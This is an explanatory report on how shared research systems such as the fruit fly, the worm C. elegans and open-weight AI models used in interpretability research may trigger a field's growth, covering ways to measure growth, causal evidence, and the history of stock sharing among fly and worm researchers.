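# Shared model organisms and research tools as triggers of a field's growth, from fruit flies to AI interpretability

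## What is a shared research system, and what would it mean for one to trigger a field's growth?

A shared research system is an organism, instrument, dataset, program or trained AI model that many independent groups use, so that they can compare and combine their results. The best-known examples come from biology, where geneticists in many countries work on the same species, such as the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the tiny worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and baker's yeast. Some fields grew quickly after separate groups began to work on one such system. The system may have caused the growth, but so may new money, a striking discovery, or a crowd of researchers who were already looking for something new to work on. Telling these causes apart requires stricter definitions of growth and cause than people usually have in mind when they say that a field "took off".

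### Model organisms and other experimental organisms

Biologists experiment on many species, but only a few are model organisms in the strict sense. *Model Organisms* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2020) defines these as non-human species that researchers study extensively to understand a range of biological phenomena, hoping that the findings will apply to other organisms, especially more complex ones such as humans. The US National Institutes of Health eventually listed thirteen, including the mouse, the zebrafish and thale cress, a small weed. The practice is older than the term, which was not in common use even in the late 1980s, according to a search of the scientific literature in *What's so special about model organisms?* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2011). The term became official in the 1990s with the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA.

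The fly differs from an animal like the pigeon partly in how much researchers hope to learn from it. Ankeny and Leonelli use "representational scope" for the range of other species to which researchers hope to extend a result, and "representational target" for the set of phenomena they study in the organism. The developmental biologist Scott Gilbert, for example, studies red-eared terrapins to learn how turtles make their shells. The scope may be turtles alone and the target a single process, but that doesn't make the research any worse. Fly and worm researchers, by contrast, study heredity, development, physiology and behaviour in one animal, and they expect much of what they find to hold for mammals.

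Model organisms also differ in practical ways. Most are small and breed quickly, which suits them to genetics, and researchers have bred or engineered a standard strain, a genetically defined line that varies as little as possible between generations. Biologists call this strain the "wild type", though it is thoroughly domesticated. The clawed frog *Xenopus*, a favourite of embryologists, is a borderline case because it takes nearly three years per generation, which makes this kind of genetics almost impossible. Ankeny and Leonelli treated it in 2011 as falling outside the category, and in 2020 as an exception within it.

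The social difference may matter most for the growth of fields. Ankeny and Leonelli observe that "worm people" hold regular meetings and exchange data, but that there are no "pigeon people". Scientists who work on pigeons meet at conferences on behaviour or neurobiology, alongside colleagues who study other organisms. Each model organism has stock centres, which check, preserve and distribute strains, and databases that the whole community contributes to. Members are expected to share as well as receive, a habit that goes back at least to the early fly geneticists, who exchanged stocks.

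A species becomes a model organism, according to Bolker's review of *Model Organisms*, when a scientific community decides that it is a reliable tool for the community's purposes. The historian of science Rheinberger (2004) argues in *Experimental Systems* that an organism can serve as a model only inside a larger experimental set-up of techniques and materials. On this view, the fruit fly is one component among several, and the central component doesn't have to be alive.

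### What a shared system can do for a field

The wider term "shared system" also covers things that don't need to represent others of their kind, such as telescopes. Otherwise unconnected groups can work with the same telescope, just as they can with the same worm strain, and this can help a field in four ways.

A shared research system can make a first experiment easier. A newcomer who orders worms from a stock centre skips the collecting and breeding, whereas Gilbert calls his terrapins a "horrible system" for anyone who wants research material on any given day. Sharing a system can also make results comparable, because two laboratories that start from the same strain can largely rule out ancestry as the reason their findings differ. It can let researchers build on earlier results, as when they identified the genes that regulate programmed cell death in *C. elegans* and later work found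 corresponding genes in humans. It can also draw researchers to common problems, as in machine learning, where new methods had to show gains on established tests such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

These effects can occur separately. A cheap instrument may bring in newcomers who work on unrelated questions, while a famous test set can concentrate a field's effort without producing anything the next group can build on. The evidence for each effect should also differ. Easier entry should show up as new contributors, particularly from outside the established laboratories, and accumulation as later work that uses earlier work.

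### Trained AI models as shared systems

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm works through a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes these numbers so that other people can download, run, inspect and alter the model.

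Activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input. Suppose a unit receives the values 4 and 1 through connections with weights 0.5 and 2. It computes 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 4. For a different input, it might receive 0 and 3 and compute 6 with the same weights. Real networks apply a further simple operation to each sum, and large ones have billions of weights.

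A developer can have every number in a model on disk and still not know how it produces an answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, whereas other research only observes their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the mechanisms inside, generally starts from an assumption that *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) states explicitly: a network's activations encode the state of its internal variables, much as a half-finished calculation on paper shows how far someone has got. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that someone understands a network's decisions if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal with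 it. The same review gives an example of how unfamiliar those mechanisms can be. A small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, had learned to do it with a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, so outsiders can apply them only to models with open weights. A public model has one clear advantage over a fly, which is that its weights can be copied exactly, whereas fly strains mutate and laboratories differ in temperature and food. Two groups can therefore examine the same activation in the same model on the same sentence.

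Some interpretability researchers draw the parallel with biology themselves. Sharkey and colleagues ask what the *Drosophila melanogaster* of mechanistic interpretability should be. Their ideal candidate would be open, cheap and easy to use, and representative of a broad range of systems. Others could repeat its training from public data, and there would be several copies trained from different random starting points. They found no consensus on a choice, and the networks researchers had mostly used, such as OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, met only some of these conditions.

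Representativeness is the hardest of these to establish. Biologists can appeal to common descent, because evolution has conserved many genes across very different animals. But Ankeny and Leonelli note that in the early years of model organism research this was largely a working assumption, because the sequence data needed to check it did not exist. A community can therefore organise itself around a system well before anyone knows how widely the findings apply.

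### How to recognise a takeoff

In this report, a takeoff is a sustained rise in the rate at which new researchers enter a field and build on one another's results. The easiest things to count measure only how many researchers enter, not whether they build on one another's results.

The most obvious sign of a field's growth is the arrival of new authors. In *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008) counted authors in six fields and fitted a model from epidemiology to the totals. In the model, people who publish on an idea pass it to others, who start to publish after a period of apprenticeship. In quantum computing, for example, the first references date from the late 1960s and 1970s, but the field stayed small for more than twenty years before growing rapidly in the mid-1990s. The estimated apprenticeship across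 the six fields ranged from 1.4 to 5 years. This delay makes it hard to date a cause of growth, because a resource that changed people's plans in one year might not affect the author counts until several years later. We also can't tell from author counts whether the newcomers used each other's work.

Counts of papers are equally easy to obtain, and they track authors closely. In all six fields Bettencourt and colleagues found the relation

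new papers = C × (new authors)^α

where C is a constant and the exponent α differs from field to field. With α = 1, twice as many new authors means twice as many new papers. In quantum computing α rose from 1 to 1.37 around 1994–95, and at the higher value a doubling of new authors goes with about 2.6 times as many papers. In research on prions, the misfolded proteins behind "mad cow disease", α was 0.78 and the same doubling gives only 1.7 times as many. So a jump in papers may reflect more people, more output per person, or both. A trivial paper also counts for as much as a great one.

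Raw totals can also mislead because nearly everything in science has been growing. In *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022) examined about 1.46 million articles on arXiv, the online repository for physics, mathematics and computer science, and found that the number of articles doubled every six years. A field that went from 100 to 200 papers in that time had only kept pace with the repository, so they measured each field by its share of the year's articles. That share still depends on how the field is defined, which is difficult for interpretability. According to Barez and colleagues, separate communities in language processing and computer vision had studied the insides of networks for years before they settled on the name "mechanistic interpretability". A search for that phrase will therefore show a steep rise, partly because existing lines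 of work took on a new name.

One way to define a field's growth is by who works with whom. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) traced co-authorship in nine fields. Each field began as small, separate clusters, but at some point most of its authors came to belong to a single network, in which A had written with B, B with C, and so on. Quantum computing reached that point at about 170 authors and nanotechnology at about 1,460. Cold fusion, the discredited claim of nuclear fusion at room temperature, produced hundreds of papers by many authors, yet *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) found that those authors never formed such a network. Anyone counting only papers could have mistaken it for a growing young field. Co-authorship also has a serious limitation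 for this subject, because two laboratories that use the same strain or download the same model may depend on each other's work for years without writing a paper together.

Reuse is the measure closest to the definition. One can count strains ordered, programs downloaded, or references to earlier work, which Singh and colleagues found to increase steadily as fields mature. But people don't use everything they download or cite everything they use. Ideas can also spread without anyone reusing materials. Orgad and colleagues report that the influence of interpretability papers is mainly conceptual, and that most citations to them do not credit a change in how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model. Counting reused code would miss this influence. Rising use of a new resource also doesn't show that the resource made the field grow, because use starts at zero and would rise even if every user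 was already in the field and would have published just as much without it.

### Accompaniment, need and trigger

People who say that a shared system "made" a field may mean that the system accompanied the field's growth, was necessary for it, or triggered it. Each claim requires different evidence, and evidence for one often only weakly supports another.

Showing that a shared resource accompanied a field's growth requires only dates and a reasonable measure of growth. If a stock centre opened in the same decade that the community expanded, it accompanied the growth, but it may have done nothing to cause it. Ankeny and Leonelli describe large amounts of funding and attention going to model organism research between the 1980s and the 2010s, with genome sequencing as the main rallying point for concentrating on a few species. Money, the official "model organism" label and better databases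 reached the same organisms in the same period, so a rise in publications on those organisms is not enough to identify the cause.

Showing that a field's growth needed a resource requires evidence of what happens without it, such as similar groups that lacked access and stalled, or a community that lost access and shrank. It also requires ruling out substitutes. Guinea pigs were used in medical research from the seventeenth century, including in work on the germ theory of disease and the discovery of vitamin C, but mice and rats had displaced them by the middle of the twentieth century, and research continued. A system can also become hard to replace because it was widely adopted. Rheinberger argues that organisms entrenched in experimental practice can resist replacement by competitors, at least for a time, so a field's dependence on fruit flies today is poor evidence that it could not have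 grown up around another organism.

The claim that a resource triggered a field's growth is about when the growth began, and is separate from the claim that the field needed the resource. Quantum computing could hardly have grown without ideas like Richard Feynman's proposal, made by 1982, and David Deutsch's proof, made by 1985, about what such machines could simulate. Yet recruitment stayed slow for years afterward. Research on carbon nanotubes began in 1991 with a new method of making these tiny carbon cylinders, and the number of authors rose quickly. Bettencourt and colleagues estimate that about 500 researchers were already primed to enter the field, many of them working on similar forms of carbon. The new method may well have triggered the growth, but it might have triggered much less without those researchers.

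To show that a shared resource triggered a field's growth, researchers need evidence that the growth came after the resource arrived, allowing for the years of apprenticeship, and that it was larger than it would otherwise have been. Nobody can observe the same field without the resource, so researchers usually use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose papers on one species rise from 100 to 150 a year after a stock centre takes it on, while papers on a comparable species outside the centre rise from 100 to 130. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 20 papers a year.

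That figure assumes that research on the two species would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which is false if the centre chose its species because more and more researchers were already using them. According to Ankeny and Leonelli, governments paid for stock centres and shared databases because they had recognised the value of model organism research and its collaborative communities in the 1980s. In those cases, some of the growth came before the resource and helped to bring it about.

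## How did the fruit fly become a common instrument of genetics?

Fruit flies lived in several American laboratories for about ten years before anyone built a field of research on them. The group that did so worked under Thomas Hunt Morgan, an embryologist at Columbia University in New York, and began its fly genetics between 1910 and 1912. Textbooks usually say Morgan chose the fly because it was convenient. A generation takes as little as ten days, families can number a thousand, and the flies tolerate ether, X-rays and constant handling. Kohler calls this explanation a founder myth in *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics* (1999), an essay that condenses his book *Lords of the Fly* (1994). He argues that the advantages were real, but that Morgan discovered them while using the flies for something else.

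*The secret lives of Drosophila flies* (Markow, 2015) reports that the entomologist Charles Woodworth bred fruit flies at Harvard just after 1900 and recommended them to his colleague William Castle. Another entomologist, Frank Lutz, then passed them to Morgan. This last step is uncertain, because Fernandus Payne, who worked with Morgan, remembered catching the first flies himself around 1907 with cut fruit on a window ledge. Fruit flies had little standing as research animals because biologists mostly gave them to students, who could collect them in gardens in autumn, breed them through the winter and replace them cheaply when they killed a culture.

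Convenience may well explain why Morgan had flies. *Drosophila melanogaster: How and Why It Became a Model Organism* (2025) still gives this explanation, saying he was looking for something cheaper than mice that would fit into a cramped laboratory. But Castle's flies were just as cheap, so convenience doesn't explain why genetics grew up around Morgan's instead.

### Why the mutants appeared at Columbia

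Morgan was testing the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries's idea that species pass through "mutating periods" in which they vary far more than usual. He hoped that intense selection would push flies into one. For about two years he found nothing remarkable. Carlson (1974), in *The Drosophila Group*, dates the change to January 1910, when flies with a dark trident pattern on the thorax appeared. Two more mutants, meaning flies with a new heritable difference, followed in March, and a white-eyed fly in early May. Morgan at first believed he had found his mutating period, and wrote a short note about it that month.

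When Morgan bred from the white-eyed fly, the trait reappeared in the regular proportions that Gregor Mendel had found in peas, and only males showed it. This tied the trait to one of the chromosomes (threadlike bodies in the cell nucleus) that differ between the sexes. A dozen or so similar mutants appeared in the following months, far more than had appeared in mice or peas, and Morgan gave up nearly all his other animals.

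Kohler explains the timing by the size of the experiments. Visible mutations occur in perhaps a few flies per hundred thousand. If the rate is 3 in 100,000, the chance of at least one mutant among *n* flies is

1 − (1 − 0.00003)^*n*

which comes to about 1.5 per cent for 500 flies and 95 per cent for 100,000. Morgan's earlier attempts to cause mutations with chemicals had involved hundreds of flies at most, whereas some of his breeding experiments around 1910 required him to inspect more than 100,000. Castle's experiments at Harvard were probably large enough too. But Castle only wanted to know whether inbred flies stayed fertile, so he saved time by counting pupae and did not examine many adults. Practice mattered as well: once Morgan had seen a few striking mutants, he began to recognise others in flies that he would earlier have passed over as extreme but normal.

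This is an inference from the design of the experiments, because nobody can count the mutants that Castle missed. The comparison is still useful for judging whether a shared organism triggers a field's growth. Having the fly was not enough, since several laboratories had it for years and only one turned it into a genetic tool.

### From crossing-over to a map

Morgan first sorted his mutants by organ, such as eyes or bristles, and gave each mutant a formula listing the hereditary factors it had or lacked. Each new mutant could force him to rewrite the others' formulas. His students replaced this scheme with a map of the chromosomes.

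Chromosomes come in pairs, one from each parent. When a female fly makes eggs, the two members of a pair can swap matching stretches, which is called crossing-over. Two genes on the same chromosome usually pass to the offspring together, but a swap between them separates them. Morgan proposed in 1911 that genes separate more often the farther apart they lie. He gave his data to Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate, who worked out the order of the genes that night. The published version, Sturtevant's *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila* (1913), placed six genes at five positions because two of them had never separated.

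An example with invented counts shows the method. Suppose a female has three mutant genes, A, B and C, on one of her X chromosomes and the normal versions on the other. Her sons get their only X chromosome from her, so their appearance reveals which versions they received. She and her sisters have 1,000 sons:

| Where the chromosomes swapped | Sons |
|---|---|
| No swap between these genes | 851 |
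| Between A and B only | 99 |
| Between B and C only | 49 |
| In both places | 1 |

The distance between two genes, in map units, is the percentage of sons in which they separated. A and B separated in 100 of the 1,000 sons (10 units), B and C in 50 (5 units), and A and C in 148 (14.8 units). A and C are the farthest apart, so B lies between them. The distance from A to C is 0.2 units less than the sum of the other two because in one son a second swap put A and C back together. Sturtevant knew that such double swaps made long distances look too short.

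Hermann Muller, another of Morgan's students, improved the method. Sturtevant had at first divided the number of separated offspring by the number of unseparated ones, and Muller pointed out that dividing by the total works better. With the old ratio, the distances in the example would be 11.1, 5.3 and 17.4, but the first two add up to only 16.4. Muller also argued for adding up short distances to get long ones, because double swaps are rare over short distances. He introduced the concept of interference to explain why double swaps are rarer than expected by chance. If swaps in the two intervals were independent, the example should contain 0.10 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5 sons with both, but it has one.

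### Why mapping produced more mutants

A map distance is an estimate that becomes more precise only slowly as more flies are counted. With 1,000 flies, a distance of 10 units has a standard error of about 0.95, and halving that error takes four times as many flies. Many biologists still doubted the whole approach, so the group had a strong reason to seek precision by running very large experiments. These experiments turned up new mutants, which had often been a nuisance under the old scheme. A map can always include more mutants, so each new one called for further crosses to find its place, and those crosses produced more mutants. Kohler compares the fly to a breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that makes more fuel than it burns.

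Such a process sustains itself only if mapping one mutant turns up at least one more on average. At 3 mutations per 100,000 flies, that would take about 33,000 flies for each mutant mapped. Kohler gives no such count. His evidence is letters from people who could not keep up, such as Morgan, who in January 1912 was "head over ears in my flies". But Morgan had already complained of a deluge in March 1911, before Sturtevant drew the first map, so the deluge began without mapping. Mapping added a use for every new mutant and a reason to keep the experiments large.

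### Rebuilding the wild fly

Wild flies were poorly suited to this work. Their chromosomes carry many hidden genes that alter the effects of other genes or kill some of the offspring, so the first crosses seldom gave the proportions that theory predicted. Results also varied among flies of the same species depending on where they came from, what they were fed and the temperature at which they were kept.

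Such differences could have led biologists to reject the method. Many already thought genes resembled the discredited hereditary particles of nineteenth-century theorists, and some thought Morgan's group had abandoned embryology and evolution merely to collect data about chromosomes. If a cross gave one distance between two genes in New York and another elsewhere, a sceptic could reasonably say that the map described only Columbia's flies, or its researchers' habits, rather than heredity in general.

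Calvin Bridges did most of the work of making the flies give reliable results. Morgan had hired him as a bottle washer, and he made his name by spotting an orange-eyed mutant with the naked eye in a bottle he was about to clean. The group first tried to correct its figures after the experiments, but this failed. Bridges then standardised the food and built incubators that held a constant temperature, which removed much of the variation. The rest came from the flies themselves, so over about a decade he bred out interfering genes and combined chromosomes from different stocks until he had flies that gave clean and repeatable results.

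Bridges kept the chromosomes that gave results in line with Mendelian theory. This raises a worry about circularity, because if a laboratory discards the flies that disagree with a theory, the remaining flies will agree with it. Muller's work partly answers this worry. Two wing mutants, beaded and truncate, seemed to break Mendel's rules because their shape varied and they never bred true. Muller used visible mutations as markers to follow whole chromosomes through many generations. He found that other genes modified the wings, and that the stocks could not breed true because flies with two copies of the mutant gene died. The interfering genes therefore obeyed the same rules as the genes on the map, at least in the cases that geneticists worked out.

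A fly standardised for mapping genes isn't necessarily suited to studying other questions. For instance, laboratory females that mate tend to die earlier than virgins, but Markow reports that the opposite seems to be true in the wild.

### The rules of exchange

Other laboratories could use the standard flies because Morgan's group sent stocks free to any qualified researcher who asked. Kohler calls the unwritten rules behind this practice a "moral economy", a phrase he takes from the historian E. P. Thompson, who used it to explain the behaviour of food rioters in eighteenth-century England. Kohler applies it to a scientific community's rules on access to tools, credit for results and authority over what to study.

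Anyone who received flies had to send flies in return if asked. This reciprocity was partly symbolic, since laboratories with large collections gave away far more than they got, but the drosophilists, as they called themselves, generally refused cash instead. Recipients also had to say how they planned to use the flies. This made it hard to take over someone else's research problem and later claim not to have known about it, and it spread news between laboratories faster than journals could.

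The stocks belonged to everyone who worked with flies. It was polite to ask before using a specially constructed stock, and everyone expected the answer to be yes. When the Swedish geneticist Gert Bonnier used one of Bridges's special stocks without asking, because he didn't know the custom, the others wondered whether they could trust him with more. A researcher might have a temporary claim on a problem, but that claim was weak too. When Curt Stern asked the group to leave him a question that he and they had both started on, Sturtevant replied that nobody had copyright on a problem.

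Morgan had practical reasons to share his flies. In 1911 and 1912, when he could not keep up with his mutants, he sent stocks to teachers in small colleges and offered them a doctorate for doing part of the work. Students could join his laboratory knowing that they would still have flies after they left. Each laboratory that repeated the mapping also made it harder to dismiss the results as peculiar to Morgan's own. Kohler goes further and says that exchange made mapping the standard form of genetics. That is plausible, but he has no comparable group that mapped genes and did not share its stocks.

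The custom of sharing has lasted, though perhaps in a narrower form. *Taking Stock of the Drosophila Research Ecosystem* (2017) traces a "fly worker ethos" back to Morgan's group and lists the free sharing of *published* materials as its first principle. Morgan's group was also expected to share new mutants before publication.

### Who got the credit

Within the group, credit went to whoever first made an idea work in an experiment. Someone who had only suggested the idea could not expect even a mention in the paper. Kohler thinks this was sensible, because people talked all day in one room and could rarely say who had thought of something first, but they could tell who had first made it work.

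The rule rewarded finished experiments, which suited Sturtevant and Bridges, who had plenty of ideas and worked steadily. It did not suit Muller, who saw the consequences of an idea very quickly but liked grand experiments that took years. He was also at a disadvantage because he had less time for experiments. Carlson describes him supporting himself as a teaching assistant, an English tutor, and a hotel clerk or bank runner, while Morgan paid Sturtevant and Bridges for their work on flies.

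Muller came to believe that Morgan had devised the rule to deny him credit. Morgan's 1916 book gave Muller chief credit, after the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen, for explaining traits that several genes control together, but the 1925 edition left out Muller's name. Sturtevant later wrote in his obituary of Morgan that everyone got full credit and that nobody cared where ideas came from. Muller asked in a letter to a friend, "How can these two things be true at the same time?"

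Muller's side of the dispute is better documented because he kept some 30,000 letters, while Morgan emptied his files every five years and Sturtevant left almost nothing contentious in his. Carlson, who worked through Muller's papers, concludes that Muller complained too much and that later accounts had romanticised Morgan. The dispute makes it hard to accept Kohler's description of the group as unusually free of fights over credit.

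Access also had limits. Muller's friend Edgar Altenburg wanted to write his thesis on flies, but he recalled more than fifty years later that Morgan had led him to a stagnant aquarium and suggested water fleas. Altenburg moved to the botany department and mapped the genes of a primrose. In 1934, the Texas geneticist Theophilus Painter complained that Bridges had learned of his unpublished work and rushed a rival paper into print. These quarrels concerned ideas and places in the laboratory, so they don't contradict Kohler, who knows of no serious abuse of the exchange system itself. Researchers could apparently keep trading flies even when they distrusted each other over credit.

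### Did abundance make generosity pay?

Kohler argues that the group shared its flies because it had more mutants and more problems than it could ever work through, so a donor lost little by giving some away and might gain from what the recipient found. Morgan likewise wrote in 1917 that the fly was "like the air we breathe" and that there was enough for all. Kohler contrasts this with searches for vitamins and hormones, where only the first finder gets the reward and secrecy is common.

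The contrast only partly supports Kohler, because such searches differ from fly genetics in the prize at stake as well as in the supply of problems. He also gives other reasons for the group's generosity. American biologists of the time admired mutual aid, particularly at the Marine Biological Laboratory at Woods Hole, where Morgan took the whole group every summer. A grant from the Carnegie Institution kept his core team together for decades, and no group of similar size and talent challenged it for almost twenty-five years. A well-funded leader without rivals risks little by sharing, even when material is fairly scarce.

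Researchers on maize, bacteria and other standard organisms later set up similar exchanges, and Kohler takes this as strong evidence of a general link between materials and morals. But he also says they imitated the fly workers, so these cases are not independent of the fly case.

The organisms that failed would be a better test of Kohler's claim about abundance. Julian Huxley hoped that *Gammarus*, a small crustacean, would become a "British drosophila", and Morgan's American opponents hoped that the flatworm *Planaria* would replace the fly. Others tried grasshoppers and fungus gnats. If Kohler is right, these animals should have yielded fewer mutants for the same effort, and the people who worked on them should have guarded their material more closely. Kohler names the animals but doesn't explain why they failed or describe their users' habits, so his list can't settle the question. It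 does show that a prominent sponsor and a deliberate plan were not enough to create a common organism. Mapping alone was not enough either. Altenburg's map showed that the method worked on primroses, yet the primrose is not among the standard organisms that Kohler lists.

### What it costs to keep the flies

The history of stock centres also casts some doubt on the idea that there was enough for everyone. Laboratories still cannot reliably freeze fly stocks, as the worm stock centre does with its worms, so someone has to move each stock to fresh food every couple of weeks. In the 1930s the California Institute of Technology, where Morgan's group had moved in 1928, kept nearly 600 stocks and employed a curator to look after them. In the same decade, a newsletter called the *Drosophila Information Service* required reciprocity by going only to laboratories that let it print a list of their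 stocks.

As fly collections grew much larger, voluntary support did not cover their costs. By the late 2010s the stock centre in Bloomington, Indiana, held more than 70,000 stocks and needed about 55 keepers, most of them part-time. In the 1990s its funders had asked it to recover some of its costs. It first asked users for voluntary payments, but too few paid, so it introduced a fee. It now needs about six orders a year to break even on a stock, and it discards some stocks that hardly anyone requests. The European centre at Umeå in Sweden relied partly on voluntary subscriptions from national research councils. Some councils never paid, even where local laboratories supported the centre, and it closed around 2000 after European funding for its running costs ended.

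The Mid-America stock centre in Ohio, which had started largely with duplicates of Muller's stocks, closed in 1997 even though reviewers praised the condition of its flies. They objected that the collection was out of date, that its labels did not follow the naming rules of the field's new shared database, and that few active fly laboratories were nearby. Many of its stocks went to Bloomington, and most of Umeå's went to a new centre in Kyoto. Because so many stocks survived, the closures are weak evidence of how fly genetics would have fared without those stocks.

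## How did C. elegans grow from one laboratory's choice into a worldwide community?

Morgan learned what fruit flies were good for by breeding them, whereas Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, England, chose an animal to fit his requirements. He wrote those requirements down in 1963, then looked for a match and settled on *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long that was little known at the time. Thousands of scientists now work on it. Because the worm community started in one laboratory, and its newsletter, stock centre and databases have known founding dates, it is easier than with the fly to check whether the growth or the shared resources came first.

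### Brenner's requirements

In June 1963 Brenner wrote to Max Perutz, head of the Laboratory of Molecular Biology, that their field had solved nearly all its "classical" problems or would within ten years. He wanted to move on to how animals develop and how nervous systems work. In the letter, reprinted in Hobert Lab's *Worm History*, he hoped to "tame a small metazoan organism" (a many-celled animal), but he could not yet name one.

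In his October proposal to the Medical Research Council, Brenner said he needed an animal that had a short life cycle, was easy to grow and was small enough to handle in large numbers, like bacteria. It also had to suit genetic analysis and have few enough cells to follow every one. Molecular biologists had made their discoveries with bacteria and viruses because these were so simple, and Brenner wanted the simplest animal that still had muscles, a gut and nerves. His first candidate, *Caenorhabditis briggsae*, had about a thousand cells and matured in three and a half days. He later switched to its close relative *C. elegans*.

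The biologist Ellsworth Dougherty, who supplied Brenner's *C. elegans*, had proposed using this group of worms for genetics in 1948. Like Castle's flies, the worms lived in a laboratory for years before a field developed around them.

Brenner got, with almost no effort, much of the uniformity that Bridges took a decade to breed into the fly, because most *C. elegans* are hermaphrodites that fertilise their own eggs. If a worm carries two different versions of a gene, on average half its offspring will too, and that share halves with each generation, falling to about one worm in a thousand after ten. Self-fertilisation also exposes new mutations, most of which have no visible effect unless an animal has two copies. When a worm with one copy fertilises itself, a quarter of its young have two. With flies, a geneticist has to cross relatives to get the same result. Occasional male worms let geneticists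 combine mutations from different stocks.

Brenner treated worms with a chemical that causes mutations. The first mutant that bred true was short and fat, and he called it "dumpy". By the early 1970s his group had found more than 300 mutations, many of which made worms move badly, and had mapped about 100 genes to the six chromosomes. He published the results in 1974 as *The genetics of Caenorhabditis elegans*, eleven years after the proposal.

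Other molecular biologists besides Brenner were looking for new subjects. Seymour Benzer turned to fly behaviour in the same decade and Gunther Stent to leeches, and Brenner told Perutz that many others were thinking along the same lines. This makes the later growth of worm research harder to interpret because, as with carbon nanotubes, many researchers were already ready to change subjects, and some of them might have studied the development of another animal if Brenner had picked one.

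### Describing the whole animal

Brenner's proposal ended with a promise to "identify every cell in the worm and trace lineages", a task that took his colleagues twenty years. John Sulston watched cells divide in living worms under a microscope and drew what he saw, and by 1983 he and others had followed every division from the fertilised egg to the adult. The pattern of divisions is almost the same in every worm. A hermaphrodite makes 1,090 body cells, of which 131 die at predictable points, leaving 959.

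John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Brenner mapped the worm's nervous system. They cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced, largely by hand, each nerve fibre from one picture to the next through about 8,000 prints. Their wiring diagram, published in 1986, shows 302 nerve cells of 118 types and roughly 8,000 connections. In 1998 the worm became the first animal with a complete DNA sequence.

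A finished description gives later experimenters a baseline. If a mutant worm has an extra nerve cell, the mutation is probably the cause, and the lineage shows which cell division to look at. In an animal whose cell numbers vary, the extra cell could be due to chance.

Ambros, Chalfie and colleagues (2025), in *From nematode to Nobel*, describe how the worm's cell lineage helped researchers study programmed cell death. In worms with a *ced-1* mutation, dead cells are not cleared away and stay visible. Ellis and Horvitz looked for further mutations that left no visible dead cells, reasoning that in some of the resulting worms the cells that normally die must have survived. This search and related ones identified three genes that promote cell death and one that prevents it. Researchers could see from the lineage which cells should have died, without repeating Sulston's years at the microscope.

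The reference works had gaps. The wiring diagram combined several worms into one standard nervous system, and a complete diagram for the male followed only in 2019. But White kept the original material and later sent eleven crates of prints, negatives and notes to the worm's anatomical archive. Staff there have digitised many of the pictures, and other researchers have reanalysed them and revised parts of the original account, which they could not have done from the published diagram alone.

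### The newsletter, the stock centre and the databases

In 1975, a year after Brenner's genetics paper, Bob Edgar started the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*, a newsletter in which laboratories shared unpublished results. By then the field's leaders also wanted a central collection of strains. The US National Institute on Aging paid for one, and the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center opened at the University of Missouri in 1979 (the centre's own website says 1978). It moved to the University of Minnesota in 1992.

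The centre filled 15 requests in its first year. It now fills about 30,000 a year from a collection of more than 27,000 strains, according to Ambros and colleagues. If the growth had been steady, requests would have doubled about every four years. Four full-time and two part-time staff do all this work, so there are about 4,500 strains per person, compared with about 1,300 stocks per keeper at the fly centre in Bloomington. Much of the difference is because the worm centre can freeze its stocks. Strains frozen in liquid nitrogen more than forty years ago still revive, and a complete frozen copy of the collection is stored in Colorado in case of a disaster in Minnesota.

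The centre saves individual researchers a lot of work. Robert Horvitz's laboratory, for example, has made tens of thousands of strains and deposited at the centre the 917 that seemed most useful to others. The centre has received more than 40,830 requests for those strains, or about 45 per strain. Without it, members of the laboratory would have had to grow and post the worms themselves, or refuse the requests.

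In Morgan's day, fly workers expected people to pass stocks along, but a laboratory that gets a strain from the Caenorhabditis Genetics Center may not pass it on outside its own organisation without written consent. The centre also supplies people who have nothing to give back. More than 4,100 laboratories obtained strains in the past ten years, but only about 1,600 are registered worm laboratories. The others include teachers and groups that mainly study other organisms, who can order a ready-made mutant to test an idea about one gene. This is good evidence that the centre makes a first experiment easier, but it doesn't show how many of these groups would otherwise have asked a colleague for the same worm.

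The databases came later. WormAtlas, begun in 1998, is an online handbook of the worm's anatomy. WormBase, which covers the worm's genes, got its name in 2000. *WormBase 2024* (Sternberg, Van Auken and colleagues, 2024) traces it back to ACeDB, a database built for the worm genome project, and before that to the *Gazette*. WormBase's curators read new papers and record each one's findings about particular genes. A researcher who finds a mutation in an unfamiliar gene can look up which cells use the gene, what happens when it fails, and whether the stock centre has a mutant.

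### RNA interference

RNA interference is the worm community's best example of what sharing can do. Cells use a gene by making RNA copies of it, which carry the instructions for a protein. If a cell contains double-stranded RNA that matches the gene, it destroys those copies, and the gene has little or no effect. Andrew Fire, Craig Mello and their colleagues reported this in worms in 1998. In one experiment, they introduced double-stranded RNA matching the gene *mex-3*, and the gene's own RNA disappeared. Biologists had seen genes silenced this way before then but didn't know what triggered it.

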